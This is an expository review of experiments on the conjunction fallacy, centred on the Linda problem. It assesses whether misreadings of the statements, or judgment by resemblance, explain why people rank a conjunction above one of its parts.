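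Macdonald and Gilhooly propose a different misunderstanding from the exclusion reading. They argue that people treat a question such as "Is Linda a bank teller?" as evidence that she may be one, since there is presumably some reason for asking. In two of their three studies, they reduced such suggestions, and participants were much less prone to the error. Setting the problem in the future could also reduce the suggestion, because nobody can know what job Linda will have in ten years.

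It is less obvious why such suggestions should favour the conjunction over "bank teller" alone. One possibility is that a more unusual description seems to need a better reason, so people might suppose that nobody would mention a feminist bank teller without one. This could explain the answer, but the answer would still be wrong, because the conjunction rule applies to whatever participants believe after reading the question. A hint that Linda is a feminist bank teller is also a hint that she is a bank teller.

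### Hearing "whether or not" as "even if not"

Defenders of the misunderstanding hypothesis object that "whether or not" is not fully neutral. Someone who promises to go to a party "whether or not you come" mainly means that they will go even if you don't. Participants may likewise have taken Tversky and Kahneman's longer wording to mean that Linda is a bank teller even if she is not a feminist. The phrase would then make readers think of Linda as not being a feminist, which is close to the reading it is supposed to prevent.

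Some of Tversky and Kahneman's data count against the idea that people read "whether or not" as "even if not". Separate groups each rated how likely one statement was, after a filler statement that Linda is a psychiatric social worker. The average rating was 3.3 for plain "bank teller", 3.9 for the version with "whether or not" and 4.5 for the conjunction. If people had read the reworded statement as "even if she is not a feminist", they should have rated it no higher than plain "bank teller", and probably lower, because not being a feminist doesn't fit Linda's description. They rated it higher. But nobody in these groups saw the reworded statement next to the conjunction, and people may be more inclined to read the phrase as "even if not" when the other statement says that Linda is a feminist.

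Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people took "whether or not" to mean that Linda had at least a weak leaning towards feminism. They regard this as further support for representativeness, since the mere mention of feminism made the statement fit Linda better. Their explanation is also a concession, because the plain and reworded statements logically cover the same cases, so if participants heard a difference between them, the new wording had added a suggestion. Participants who pictured a bank teller with mild feminist sympathies and contrasted her with a committed activist might still not have been comparing a group with a part of that group.

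The complaint is weaker against "may or may not", which is hard to read as "even if not". Agnoli and Krantz used that phrase and still found an error rate of 69%. But the phrase is still open to Mascarenhas's objection that such wordings express ignorance about whether Linda is a feminist. If anything, it expresses that ignorance more openly.

### What a clearer sentence gives away

Suppose a participant understands "Linda is a bank teller" but makes a real error by judging on resemblance and never considering that feminist bank tellers are also bank tellers. Adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" makes the overlap much easier to see, so the same participant may now answer correctly. The experimenter may then take the drop in errors as evidence that the original wording was misleading, even though this participant had understood it.

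According to the nested-sets hypothesis, people commit the conjunction fallacy because they overlook that one set lies inside the other. The hypothesis predicts that highlighting this structure will reduce errors, whether the problem is about probabilities or frequencies (Neace, Michaud and colleagues, 2008, *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?*). A fall in errors after a rewording therefore fits both the exclusion reading and the nested-sets hypothesis.

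The same difficulty comes up in research on "if". In an experiment by Rumain, Connell and Braine that Politzer describes, participants learned that if there is a dog in a box, there is an orange in the box, and that there is no dog. In 70% of cases they concluded, invalidly, that there is no orange. The rate fell to 30% when they also learned that if there is a tiger in the box, there is an orange. According to Politzer, "if there is a dog" suggests "only if there is a dog", and the statement about the tiger cancels that suggestion. But the added statement also gives participants a counterexample, a box with an orange and no dog. This would also help someone who had understood "if" correctly but had not thought that the box could contain an orange without a dog.

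Tversky and Kahneman gave the rating version of the Linda problem, with the original wording, to 64 graduate students in the social sciences who had taken several statistics courses. Only 36% rated the conjunction higher, compared with 82% of the undergraduates without statistical training. The obvious explanation is that the graduate students knew more about probability, but training may also affect how people read. Politzer found that science students interpreted "if" in the logician's sense more often than arts students did, although neither group had studied formal logic. He thinks the science students were more willing to treat the task as a formal game in which words have their literal meanings. The graduate students may have taken "bank teller" more literally for the same reason.

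Hints about the overlap help, but an explicit explanation of it did not persuade most students in one experiment. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two arguments about Linda and asked which was more convincing. One argument was that "bank teller" is the more likely description, because it covers all the feminist bank tellers and also the non-feminist ones, and Linda might belong to the second group. The other was that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Sixty-five percent of the students chose the argument from resemblance.

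Neither explanation of the falls easily accounts for this result. The correct argument makes the intended meaning of "bank teller" clear and points out the overlap, yet most students preferred the argument from resemblance. A defender of the misunderstanding hypothesis could reply that only the argument from resemblance uses the sketch, so students who assumed that the sketch must matter may have found the correct argument true but irrelevant. However, a defender who says this has given up the exclusion reading and is relying instead on the idea that people mistake the goal of the task.

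*Exploring the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (Pagin, 2019) tested the exclusion reading and the nested-sets hypothesis in one experiment with 157 participants. One change to the problem targeted the exclusion reading and another targeted the failure to see that the bank tellers include the feminist ones, but neither made much difference.

Pagin measured the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an error are the number of people who make it divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio compares these odds with and without the change. A ratio of 1 means no effect. The ratio was 0.84 for the change aimed at the exclusion reading and 1.47 for the one aimed at nested sets. If 85% of people made the error on a problem, a ratio of 0.84 would shift that rate by only about two points, and 1.47 would lower it to about 79%.

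Pagin also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about seven times as probable if the first change had no effect as under the exclusion hypothesis. They were about ten times as probable if the second change had no effect as under the nested-sets hypothesis.

These figures depend on how large an effect each hypothesis predicts. For nested sets, Pagin's central prediction was that the change would divide the odds of an error by about 20, enough to lower an error rate of 85% to about 21%. A supporter of the hypothesis could reasonably expect a smaller effect. For the exclusion reading, Pagin allowed for small effects as well as large ones, on a scale set by dividing the odds by between four and five. The fall from 82% to 57% in Tversky and Kahneman's studies divides the odds by 3.4, so Pagin's experiment counts as a failure to find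 an effect of roughly that size, though it was too small to rule out a slight one.

### Politzer and Noveck's experiment

Politzer and Noveck's problem about Daniel, the medical student, can avoid this difficulty. Saying explicitly that he "entered Medical School and graduated" makes the overlap easier to see but also strengthens the contrast with "entered Medical School", so the two explanations predict opposite results.

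Politzer reports that errors were more common when the conjunction was explicit. Across all of Politzer and Noveck's problems, the average error rate was 40% with an explicit conjunction and 28% with an implicit one, as in "graduated". This is good evidence that wording can produce errors by changing what the shorter statement suggests, and the nested-sets hypothesis has trouble explaining it.

The philosopher Rodrigo Moro argues in *On the Nature of the Conjunction Fallacy* (2009) that even a 40% error rate is lower than Politzer and Noveck's account predicts. The explicit problems set "A" beside "A and B", just as the Linda problem does. If this contrast leads people to choose the conjunction about Linda, the error rate in the explicit problems should also be close to 80%.

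The Daniel problem strengthens Moro's objection. Daniel is brilliant and determined, so if he entered medical school he very probably graduated. The other two options were that he graduated and that he dropped out for lack of interest. If a reader took "entered Medical School" to exclude both, it would cover very little, perhaps that Daniel failed his exams or is still a student. The conjunction is clearly the right answer under this exclusion reading, so almost everyone who read it that way should have preferred the conjunction, but only 53% of participants made the error on this problem.

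Medical school suits Daniel, whereas bank telling doesn't suit Linda. This difference should not matter under the exclusion reading, which makes the right answer depend only on how likely B is if A is true. It should matter if people judge by representativeness, because "Daniel entered Medical School" already fits the description, so adding that he graduated improves the fit less. Representativeness therefore better explains why errors were rarer than in the Linda problem, and the exclusion reading better explains why the explicit wording produced more errors than the implicit one.

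### Asking people what they understood

Dulany and Hilton took a more direct approach in most of their four experiments by asking people how they read the single statement. In the third, they added information to produce a particular interpretation. Adding information avoids the risk that people report whatever reading justifies their answer, but it may also hint that the two statements overlap.

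Dulany and Hilton found no evidence of genuine fallacies in their fourth experiment. People who reported judging by resemblance tended to favour the conjunction, and they also tended to report reading the single statement differently from how it was intended. If resemblance had produced the errors without affecting interpretation, many of these people should have reported the intended reading.

Their overall range of 0% to 38% is harder to interpret, because the incidence of genuine fallacies can be low either because people who understand the statement reason well or because few people understand it as intended. Suppose that 40 people out of 100 read the statement as intended and 20 of them still prefer the conjunction. Only 20% of the whole group have committed the fallacy, but that is half of those who understood the statement. The fourth experiment avoids this ambiguity, because if nobody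 committed the fallacy, the error rate among those who understood was zero. For results higher in the range, a low incidence does not show that people who understand the statement reason well.

Tversky and Kahneman had also checked how people interpreted the statements, and found almost no sign of misreading. In one study, 93 people ranked the likelihood of four possible results of a Wimbledon final involving Bjorn Borg, who had just won his fifth title there. 72% of them ranked "lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "lose the first set". A separate group of 56 students looked at sequences of won and lost sets and marked whether each was consistent with each statement. Nearly all of them counted a match in which Borg lost the first set and went on to win as a case of "Borg will lose the first set", so they were not reading the shorter statement as "lose the first set and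 the match".

This is a sensible check, but it differs quite a bit from the original task. The students who marked the sequences had not ranked the statements. They were also checking statements against known results, which encourages literal reading. For example, a waiter who hears "Coffee" will bring it black, but if asked whether a cup of white coffee is coffee, he will say yes.

Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists short case histories, each with a list of symptoms to rank by probability. One case described a woman with a blood clot in her lungs ten days after an operation. Shortness of breath is typical of her condition, and partial paralysis is very rare. The instructions asked how probable it was that each symptom would be "among the conditions experienced by the patient", and added that she could have more than one. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the internists ranked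 the combination of a typical and a rare symptom as more probable than the rare symptom.

At the end, 62 of the physicians answered a question about whether they had taken each symptom to be the only one the patient had or to be among her symptoms. Sixty chose the second answer. Unlike the wording "whether or not", the instructions discouraged a misreading without drawing attention to the fact that one option included another.

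However, neither answer to the follow-up question describes the exclusion reading of "partial paralysis", which is "partial paralysis without shortness of breath". A physician who had read the option that way, and who thought the patient might also have calf pain, could honestly have said that paralysis was "among" her symptoms. Under that reading, the conjunction would have been the right choice, since a patient with a clot in her lungs is very likely to be short of breath. The 60 answers therefore rule out the more extreme misreading, that paralysis was her only symptom, but not the exclusion reading, which matters most.

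The physicians' reactions to their errors are harder to reconcile with the misunderstanding hypothesis. In a group discussion, Tversky and Kahneman confronted another 24 physicians, mostly hospital residents, with their errors on the same questionnaire. A few mentioned "the nature of clinical experience", but they did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. If they had meant paralysis without shortness of breath, they could easily have said so.

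## What happens when "A and not B" is offered as a separate option?

Rewording the single statement may introduce new suggestions. Another method leaves "Linda is a bank teller" unchanged and adds a third statement, "Linda is a bank teller and is not active in the feminist movement". In this three-option format, participants see A, A-and-B and A-and-not-B together. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, give the critics some credit for it, because the suspicion that people read A as "A and not B" led experimenters to control their materials more carefully. Many people still choose a conjunction in this format, so defenders of the misunderstanding hypothesis have had to look for other possible misunderstandings.

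### Why a third option should block the exclusion reading

The exclusion reading depends on a contrast that makes the shorter statement, "bank teller", seem to deny that Linda is a feminist. This reading no longer makes sense when "bank teller and not a feminist" is a separate option, because it would mean the experimenter had listed the same option twice in different words. *What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?* points out that this would be uncooperative. The assumption that speakers cooperate therefore leads people towards the exclusion reading when there are two options and away from it when there are three.

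Offering "A and not B" as a separate option changes only the last of the four steps that Politzer describes. Participants can still assume that the sketch matters and that Linda's feminism is the point at issue, perhaps more than before, because two of the three statements now mention it. They can also still take "probable" to mean "plausible", or think that the experimenter wants their opinion of Linda.

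The third statement makes the problem easier in one respect. Every bank teller either is an active feminist or isn't, so the two longer statements split bank tellers into two groups, and anyone who notices this can see that "bank teller" includes both. According to the nested-sets hypothesis, this should reduce errors even among people who did not misread the statements. A fall in errors would then be as ambiguous as it is after a rewording. A high error rate is more informative, because participants have made the error despite a safeguard against misreading and a fairly strong hint about the answer.

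### An early test

Morier and Borgida (1984) offered "A and not B" as a third option in *The conjunction fallacy: A task specific phenomenon?*, before most of the arguments for the exclusion reading appeared. Their paper came out a year after Tversky and Kahneman's and seven years before Politzer and Noveck's. They tried several sets of options to find out how far the errors came from misunderstandings of particular problems. With "A and not B" among the options, 77% of participants still made the conjunction error.

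That is not far below the 82% and 85% that Tversky and Kahneman found with two statements. But on problems that do not strongly encourage people to judge by representativeness, Morier and Borgida's changes lowered the error rate without eliminating the errors. They concluded that misunderstanding contributes to the errors, and that how much it contributes depends on the problem.

### Blond hair and blue eyes

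Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson reported the best-known experiments with this format in *The Conjunction Fallacy: A Misunderstanding about Conjunction?* (2004). Their Scandinavia problem has no character sketch. Participants learn that Scandinavia has a higher percentage of people with blond hair and blue eyes than any other part of Europe, although every combination of hair and eye colour occurs there. In the frequency version, they imagine 100 Scandinavians chosen at random and say which group is the largest: those with blond hair, those with blond hair and blue eyes, or those with blond hair but not blue eyes. The probability version is about a single Scandinavian chosen at random. The researchers also wrote a volleyball problem with the same two versions.

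The remark that every combination occurs rules out one explanation for wrong answers. Someone who believed that all blond Scandinavians have blue eyes would think the first two groups were the same size, and might tick either. Some researchers suspect that some errors in choice tasks arise this way, because people have to pick between options they consider equal. Participants in the Scandinavia problem know that some blond people have eyes of another colour, so they have good reason to think the blond group is larger.

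In *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) dispute what the experiment shows but accept its figures. In the frequency version of the Scandinavia problem, 46% of participants chose "blond hair and blue eyes". If those who chose "blond hair and not blue eyes" are also counted as wrong, the error rate is 61%. So 15% must have chosen that third option, and the remaining 39% chose "blond hair", the correct answer. Moro gives higher average error rates for the experiments as a whole, 74% for the probability versions and 66% for the frequency versions.

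Both 46% and 61% are defensible error rates, because neither conjunction can describe a larger group than "blond hair" does. But the higher figure is easy to misinterpret, because random choice would break the conjunction rule half the time with two options and two thirds of the time with three, so 61% is no higher than guessing would produce. The better evidence is that three times as many people chose the conjunction that fits the image of a Scandinavian as chose the one that doesn't.

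We can roughly correct for guessing by assuming that everyone who chose "blond hair and not blue eyes" was guessing, and that guessers chose all three options equally often. Guessers would then make up 45% of the participants. Non-guessers who chose "blond hair and blue eyes" would make up 31%, and non-guessers who chose "blond hair" would make up 24%. So only 31% of all participants would have made a considered error, but they would be more than half of those who weren't guessing.

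The problem's opening sentence may also push some people towards the conjunction. It contains the words "blond hair and blue eyes", which one of the options repeats. A hasty reader could confuse the combination that sets Scandinavia apart in Europe with the most common description of the people who live there. This would be a real mistake, close to what Tversky and Kahneman mean by judging on representativeness, but it could also come from careless reading.

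Tentori's later chapter accepts that errors are less common in the three-option format than in the original problems. It concludes that experimenters should block the exclusion reading to tell real errors from apparent ones, but that this reading can't be the main cause of the errors. A comparison with the Linda problem isn't enough to establish the second conclusion. If the fall from 85% to 46% were entirely due to the third option, the exclusion reading would explain almost half of the original errors. But the Scandinavia problem also differs from the Linda problem in its subject, its lack of a sketch and its question about numbers of people, any of which could have lowered the rate.

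### Checking how people read the options

Tentori, Bonini and Osherson also asked participants "implication questions" about whether "X and Y" implies X and whether it implies Y. Most said it implies both, and most of those who did had still judged the conjunction more probable than X. The questions were mainly a check on how participants understood "and", because someone who took "blond hair and blue eyes" to cover everyone with either feature should deny that it implies blond hair.

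The answers also bear on the exclusion reading. If "has blond hair" meant "has blond hair and not blue eyes", then having blond hair and blue eyes would rule it out, not imply it. A participant who accepts the implication is therefore using the shorter phrase in its intended sense, at least while answering that question. A question about what follows from what encourages literal reading, so participants may have read the same words less literally a few minutes earlier. The same caveat applies to the students who marked sequences of sets for the Borg problem.

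Wedell and Moro (2008), in *Testing boundary conditions for the conjunction fallacy*, provide the comparison missing from the Scandinavia study. They checked how participants interpreted the single statement when given two options and when given three. About 10% misread it with three options, and many more did with two, but participants made no fewer conjunction errors with three options.

In the check, a substantial number of people given the usual two-option task reported a reading that the experimenter did not intend, so Adler, Politzer and Noveck were right that the wording is a problem. The claim that the wording causes most of the errors is much harder to defend, because removing most of the misreading did not remove many of the wrong answers.

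The size of the expected fall in errors depends on how often people who understand the options still answer wrongly (e). The table applies the earlier formula, m + (1 − m) × e, where m is the proportion of people who misread the options. It sets m at an invented 50% with two options and at Wedell and Moro's 10% with three.

| Error rate among those who understand (e) | Two options, 50% misread | Three options, 10% misread | Expected fall |
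|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 28% | 32 points |
| 60% | 80% | 64% | 16 points |
| 90% | 95% | 91% | 4 points |

The misunderstanding hypothesis holds that most people reason well once they understand the statement. If that is right, adding "A and not B" as a third option should have a large effect. It should have almost none if nearly everyone who stops misreading the statement still prefers the conjunction. Wedell and Moro's result looks like the second case, with almost no effect.

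The same arithmetic can explain Morier and Borgida's findings. When a description strongly suggests B, most people would choose the conjunction however they read the single statement, so correcting the misreading changes few answers. When the description suggests B less strongly, e is lower, so more of the people who stop misreading will answer correctly, even if the share of people who misread is the same in both cases.

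Two things could explain how so many people could misread a statement without the misreading affecting their answers. They may have chosen the conjunction first and then, when the experimenter asked, reported a reading that made sense of it. Or the same people may be prone to both mistakes. Dulany and Hilton found that participants who judged by resemblance also tended to report unintended readings. If thinking about how well Linda fits the role of feminist makes people both contrast the two statements and prefer the conjunction, then removing the contrast will not remove the preference.

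A defender of the hypothesis can object that the third option may have removed one misunderstanding and introduced another, leaving the error rate unchanged. This is possible, but the two effects would have to be about the same size, and the defender has to say what the new misunderstanding is.

### What else "blond hair" could mean

Hertwig and colleagues offer one possible explanation, drawn from Hertwig's earlier work. Asking for the most numerous group is in effect asking for a ranking, and the entries in most familiar rankings don't overlap. An Olympic medal table, for example, doesn't list both a country and one of its regions. Participants may therefore assume that the experimenter's groups don't overlap. Hertwig and colleagues acknowledge that Tentori, Bonini and Osherson discouraged people from reading "blond hair" as "blond hair and not blue eyes", a reading that would separate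 the groups.

It is hard to see how else people could separate them. Suppose a participant believes that 40 of the 100 Scandinavians have blond hair and blue eyes and that 30 have blond hair but not blue eyes.

| How the participant understands "blond hair" | Size of that group | Largest group on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, whatever the eye colour | 70 | Blond hair |
| Blond hair and not blue eyes | 30 | Blond hair and blue eyes |
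| Blond hair, but in neither of the other two groups | 0 | Blond hair and blue eyes |

The last row shows what strict separation requires when "blond hair and not blue eyes" is a separate option. The first group is empty, because every blond person belongs to one of the other two. Anyone who understood the list this way should find it baffling and never choose "blond hair", yet 39% of participants chose it. The reply could still apply to some of the others, but only if they accepted a list with an impossible option.

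Hertwig and colleagues' own data show little sign of this. When they asked people how many of the 100 belonged to each group, the average estimates were 56 for blond hair and 30 for blond hair and not blue eyes. The two estimates should be equal under the exclusion reading, and the estimate for blond hair should be zero if the groups are separate. Hertwig and colleagues can answer that people assume separate groups only when they have to rank or choose. If so, participants who had just chosen "blond hair and blue eyes" should, if asked, say that a blond person with blue eyes does not belong in the "blond hair" group. The implication questions were close to this one, and most participants gave the opposite answer.

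Mascarenhas's ignorance reading is a more promising candidate. On this reading, the shorter statement suggests that nobody can tell whether B is true. The third option does not block this reading and may even encourage it. If a speaker could have said "and a feminist" or "and not a feminist" but says neither, listeners have good reason to think the speaker doesn't know. They can't conclude that both longer statements are false, because one of them must be true of any bank teller. Checks for the exclusion reading could also miss the ignorance reading, since a person who takes the shorter statement to mean "I can't tell whether she is a feminist" will readily agree that Linda might be one.

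This reading can explain the errors in the Scandinavia problem, though, only if people feel sure about a stranger's eye colour. Some people may feel that sure of Linda's feminism, but participants know nothing about a randomly chosen Scandinavian except where the person lives, and they read in the problem that every combination of colours occurs. They should accept that the eye colour is unknown, so q, the probability they give to the claim of ignorance, should be close to 1. To produce the error, P(B given A) would have to be greater than q, but it is probably much lower. The 40 and 30 in the example are the rounded averages that Hertwig and colleagues' participants gave for the two longer descriptions, and these figures imply a chance of about 57% that a blond Scandinavian has blue eyes. The ignorance reading therefore predicts that most people will choose "blond hair".

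The misunderstanding should have even less influence in the frequency version. "Linda is a bank teller" is a statement someone might make, and a listener can wonder why the speaker said no more. "Individuals who have blond hair" only identifies some members of a crowd. Even if a participant adds "whose eye colour I can't tell", the phrase still refers to the blond people. Errors should therefore drop sharply when the question changes from the probability of a statement to the size of a group. In Moro's averages for Tentori, Bonini and Osherson's problems, they drop by only eight percentage points, from 74% to 66%. Wedell and Moro, who used three options in all their problems, found that switching from probabilities to frequencies had no effect on the error rate.

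The implication questions are also a problem for the ignorance reading. Knowing that someone has blond hair and blue eyes does not imply that the person's eye colour is unknown, so people with this reading should have rejected the implication that most participants accepted. They may have dropped the reading when the question changed, but defenders would then be relying on an interpretation that appears only in the one task where participants aren't asked about it.

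### The single statement as an unhelpful answer

Participants might also understand every option correctly and still think that "blond hair" is a poor answer. If someone asks whether a friend's new baby is a boy or a girl, the reply "It's a baby" is certain to be true but doesn't answer the question. In the Scandinavia problem, the opening sentence mentions blue eyes, and so do two of the three options. A participant could reasonably think that the experimenter wants to know whether blond Scandinavians usually have blue eyes, and "blond hair" doesn't answer that question either.

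People with this misunderstanding misunderstand the goal of the task, not any word in it, so they would pass all the checks described so far. Unlike representativeness, this misunderstanding also explains why 15% of participants chose "blond hair and not blue eyes". They may have believed that most blond Scandinavians have eyes of another colour. Of the 61% who chose one of the longer descriptions, about three quarters chose blue eyes, which is a believable split of opinion on whether most blond Scandinavians have them. Because the single statement looks more evasive when both longer ones are available, the third option could create this misunderstanding while removing the exclusion reading. That would explain why errors did not fall in Wedell and Moro's comparison.

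On this account, someone who ignores the single statement compares only P(A and B) with P(A and not B), so how likely A is should make no difference, as under the exclusion reading. Wedell and Moro's data can test this prediction because some of their problems joined a likely event to an unlikely one, as in the Linda problem, and others joined two likely events. In both experiments, people made fewer errors when both events were likely.

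Representativeness explains this more easily, just as it does the relatively low error rate in Politzer and Noveck's problem about Daniel. Defending the idea that A is an unhelpful answer would require showing either that participants thought B less likely given A in the problems with two likely events, or that they find a safe answer less evasive when it is also likely. The second suggestion has some appeal, but accepting it means giving up the claim that participants were comparing only the two longer statements.

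A more direct test would change the other options. If the list also included people with red hair and people with brown hair, the question would be partly about hair, and "blond hair" would be a sensible answer. If people had avoided it only because it seemed unhelpful, many more should now choose it. If they were judging by resemblance, most should still choose "blond hair and blue eyes". Tversky and Kahneman partly did this with their list of eight statements about Linda. "Bank teller" was one of several occupations on the list, so it was hardly an evasive thing to say about her, yet the error rate was as high as with two statements. But the list had no "A and not B", so the exclusion reading could have caused the errors instead.

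A defender of the misunderstanding hypothesis can therefore explain the long-list results by the exclusion reading and the three-option results by the wish to be helpful. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, but people make the error in both settings, and a single tendency to judge by resemblance would explain both results. *From is to ought, and back* says that critics have raised almost every conceivable worry of this kind, and attributes their persistence to how basic and surprising the error seems.

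Bets should help to test the misunderstanding hypothesis, because a person who is betting has no reason to avoid a safe but uninformative answer such as "It's a baby." In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson offered people bets on statements of the forms A, A-and-B and A-and-not-B, and the participants still often violated the conjunction rule.

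## Does the effect survive when no one compares the two statements, or when money is at stake?

The exclusion reading depends on people seeing "Linda is a bank teller" near a statement that calls her a feminist. If one group sees only the shorter statement and another sees only the conjunction, nobody can contrast the two, so this reading should disappear. Researchers use bets to test for other misreadings, because someone trying to win money has little reason to care which statement is more plausible or more helpful. They have found a preference for the conjunction both with separate groups and with bets. But a difference between separate groups could have explanations that don't apply when one person judges both statements, and in one experiment with money most people gave the right answer.

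### One statement for each group

When Tversky and Kahneman had separate groups rate the statements, "bank teller" averaged 3.3 out of 9 and the conjunction 4.5. The "bank teller" group read no statements that mentioned feminism, so they had no reason to think the experimenter was ruling it out. The difference is a conjunction effect, because no one person gave both ratings.

These ratings can also be used to test the exclusion reading. If seeing the conjunction had made many students read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", those who rated both statements together should have rated "bank teller" lower than those who saw it without the conjunction. They rated it slightly higher, at an average of 3.5, and gave the conjunction an average of 5.6. The gap between the statements grew from 1.2 to 2.1 points because the rating of the conjunction rose. Comparisons across groups on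 a nine-point scale are rough, and people who rate two statements together may exaggerate the difference between them. Still, the rating of "bank teller" hardly differed between the groups, which counts against the exclusion reading.

Tversky and Kahneman found a similar result with rankings. Participants first ranked a full list of statements about either Linda or an invented man called Bill, who sounds like an accountant but not like a jazz player. They then ranked a list about the other person that contained either the conjunction or its two parts, but not both. Relative to the five filler statements, the untrained students ranked "feminist bank teller" 3.3 on average and "bank teller" 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. Students who saw all the statements about Linda together produced the same averages.

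This is less convincing than the ratings, because the list with "bank teller" also included "Linda is active in the feminist movement", so participants could still contrast the two. They had also just ranked a list in which one of Bill's hobbies appeared both alone and joined to a job, which could have led them to expect such contrasts.

The study of internists avoids both problems. The physicians first ranked lists that contained only one of the two critical options, and in the blood-clot case the list with partial paralysis did not mention shortness of breath. Across the five cases, the combination of a typical and a rare symptom had an average rank of 2.8, compared with 4.3 for the rare symptom alone. When both options were on the same list, the averages were 2.7 and 4.6. The rare symptom was therefore ranked as slightly less likely when the combination was also listed, as the exclusion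 reading predicts, but the change is small, and adding an option to a list tends to push the others down anyway.

Statistical training made no difference in the separate lists. The doctoral students in decision science gave "feminist bank teller" an average position of 3.1 and "bank teller" one of 4.3, similar to the untrained students' averages. Training did help the graduate students who rated only the two statements, side by side. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that training leaves the intuition unchanged but helps people recognise that the conjunction rule should override it, and that people can recognise this only when they have both statements to compare.

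### Forecasting a diplomatic crisis

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that both this suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland would happen that year. The forecasters also judged the probability of a fall in American oil consumption, and 245 students judged other events, including a flood, in the same way.

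| Outcome | Added event | Who judged it | Outcome alone | With the added event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California causes it | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

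(These averages are geometric means, which a few very large estimates affect less than they affect an ordinary average.)

The exclusion reading can't plausibly explain these results. To read the shorter outcome as "a suspension of relations without an invasion of Poland", a forecaster would have to think of an invasion unprompted. Doing so should raise the forecaster's estimate, because an invasion is one way relations could break down.

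Tversky and Kahneman argue that the added event raises estimates by providing a cause. People naturally ask how likely a diplomatic break would be if Russia invaded Poland. That probability is much higher than the probability that both will happen, and it raises their estimate of the conjunction. Adding the invasion more than tripled the average estimate for the break, but adding a price rise increased the average estimate for a sharp fall in oil consumption by only about 60%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that anyone who imagines such a fall will think of high prices anyway, so mentioning them raises the estimate less.

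Adding a motive can have the same effect. In another problem, students read about Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation. They ranked possible findings of the investigation by likelihood, and the instructions reminded them that more than one could be true. When one possible finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than drug addiction. The figure was 50% when the statement added that he had done it to stop the employee talking to the police. The longer statement can't be more probable than the shorter one, because it rules out every other motive, such as revenge or self-defence.

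### Why a group difference is not an individual error

A defender of the misunderstanding hypothesis can point out that nobody in these comparisons has broken the conjunction rule. A forecaster who gave the diplomatic break a probability of 0.14% might have given the invasion and the break together 0.05%, if asked. Because Tversky and Kahneman compared groups whose beliefs were not expected to differ, many people in the first group would probably have given the longer scenario a higher figure if they had received it instead. But reading about Poland might also have changed their view of the break. Someone who had not considered an invasion could reasonably raise the probability of a break to 0.6% after reading about one, and then consistently give the two events together 0.47%.

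Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows how this can happen without any misreading. They asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7, although this group includes every seven-letter word ending in "-ing". These students knew plenty of "-ing" words, but the question did not bring them to mind. Their estimates were poor because they searched their memories incompletely, which is different from believing that part of a group can be larger than the whole. The forecasters who never thought of Poland may have made the same mistake.

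The longer scenario might also give people new information. If the organiser of a forecasting study mentions an invasion of Poland, a participant may suppose that informed people consider it a real possibility. Macdonald and Gilhooly made a similar suggestion about Linda. It could not justify the error in someone who judged both statements, because that person had the hint when judging each one, but when separate groups judge the statements, only one group gets it.

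Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) develop this idea into a general theory in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*. They distinguish games of chance, where everyone is equally ignorant of the outcome and learns nothing from it, from most everyday situations, where an outcome may reveal something new. In everyday situations, they argue, people judge how likely an outcome is by how little it would surprise them.

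They base their measure of surprise on how much noticing a pattern shortens a description. Recording 20 coin tosses one by one takes 20 symbols, but if they are all heads, "20 heads" records the same result much more briefly. That result is surprising because it suggests that the coin is biased. By this measure, four heads followed by two tails is less surprising than four heads, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one.

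Maguire and colleagues prove that this can always happen if the sequence of events is long enough. In a typical record of 1,000 coin tosses, for example, about 500 are heads. The whole record is an unsurprising conjunction, but it contains a smaller and very surprising one, because a record of just the heads would be an unbroken run of about 500.

In one experiment, Maguire and colleagues reworded the usual problems so that participants had nothing to learn from the outcome. In another, they let participants learn how the events in a problem came about. The effect weakened in both experiments. This supports the theory, but as with other rewordings, clearer information about how events come about may also make it easier to see which outcomes include others.

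Even if the theory correctly describes how people judge likelihood, the conjunction is the right answer only if "probable" means "unsurprising". Tversky and Kahneman had already considered almost the same example in 1983. They agreed that four heads in a row are more surprising than four heads followed by two tails, but said it would be absurd to bet on the longer sequence. When they talked with participants, they also found no sign that anyone had taken "probable" to mean "unsurprising". But a bet is a better test than a discussion, because finding an outcome unsurprising doesn't help anyone win money on it.

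### Hypothetical and real bets

Suppose one ticket pays out if Linda is a bank teller, and another pays the same amount if she is a bank teller and a feminist. The first ticket wins whenever the second does, and it also wins if she is a bank teller but not a feminist. The first ticket can therefore never do worse than the second, and someone can work this out without deciding what "probable" means.

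A bet does not prevent the exclusion reading, though. A participant who takes "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't a feminist will expect a ticket on that statement to lose if she turns out to be a feminist. A larger prize would not change that participant's choice.

Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement they would bet on if they could win $10, and 56% chose the conjunction, compared with 85% when the question was about probability. They suggest that thinking about a bet draws attention to the case in which one bet wins and the other loses, which helps some people notice that "bank teller" is the safer choice. The bet may also have corrected a misreading of "probable". Either explanation would account for the fall, but not for the 56% who still chose the conjunction. However, the bet was imaginary and could not have been settled, because Linda is fictional.

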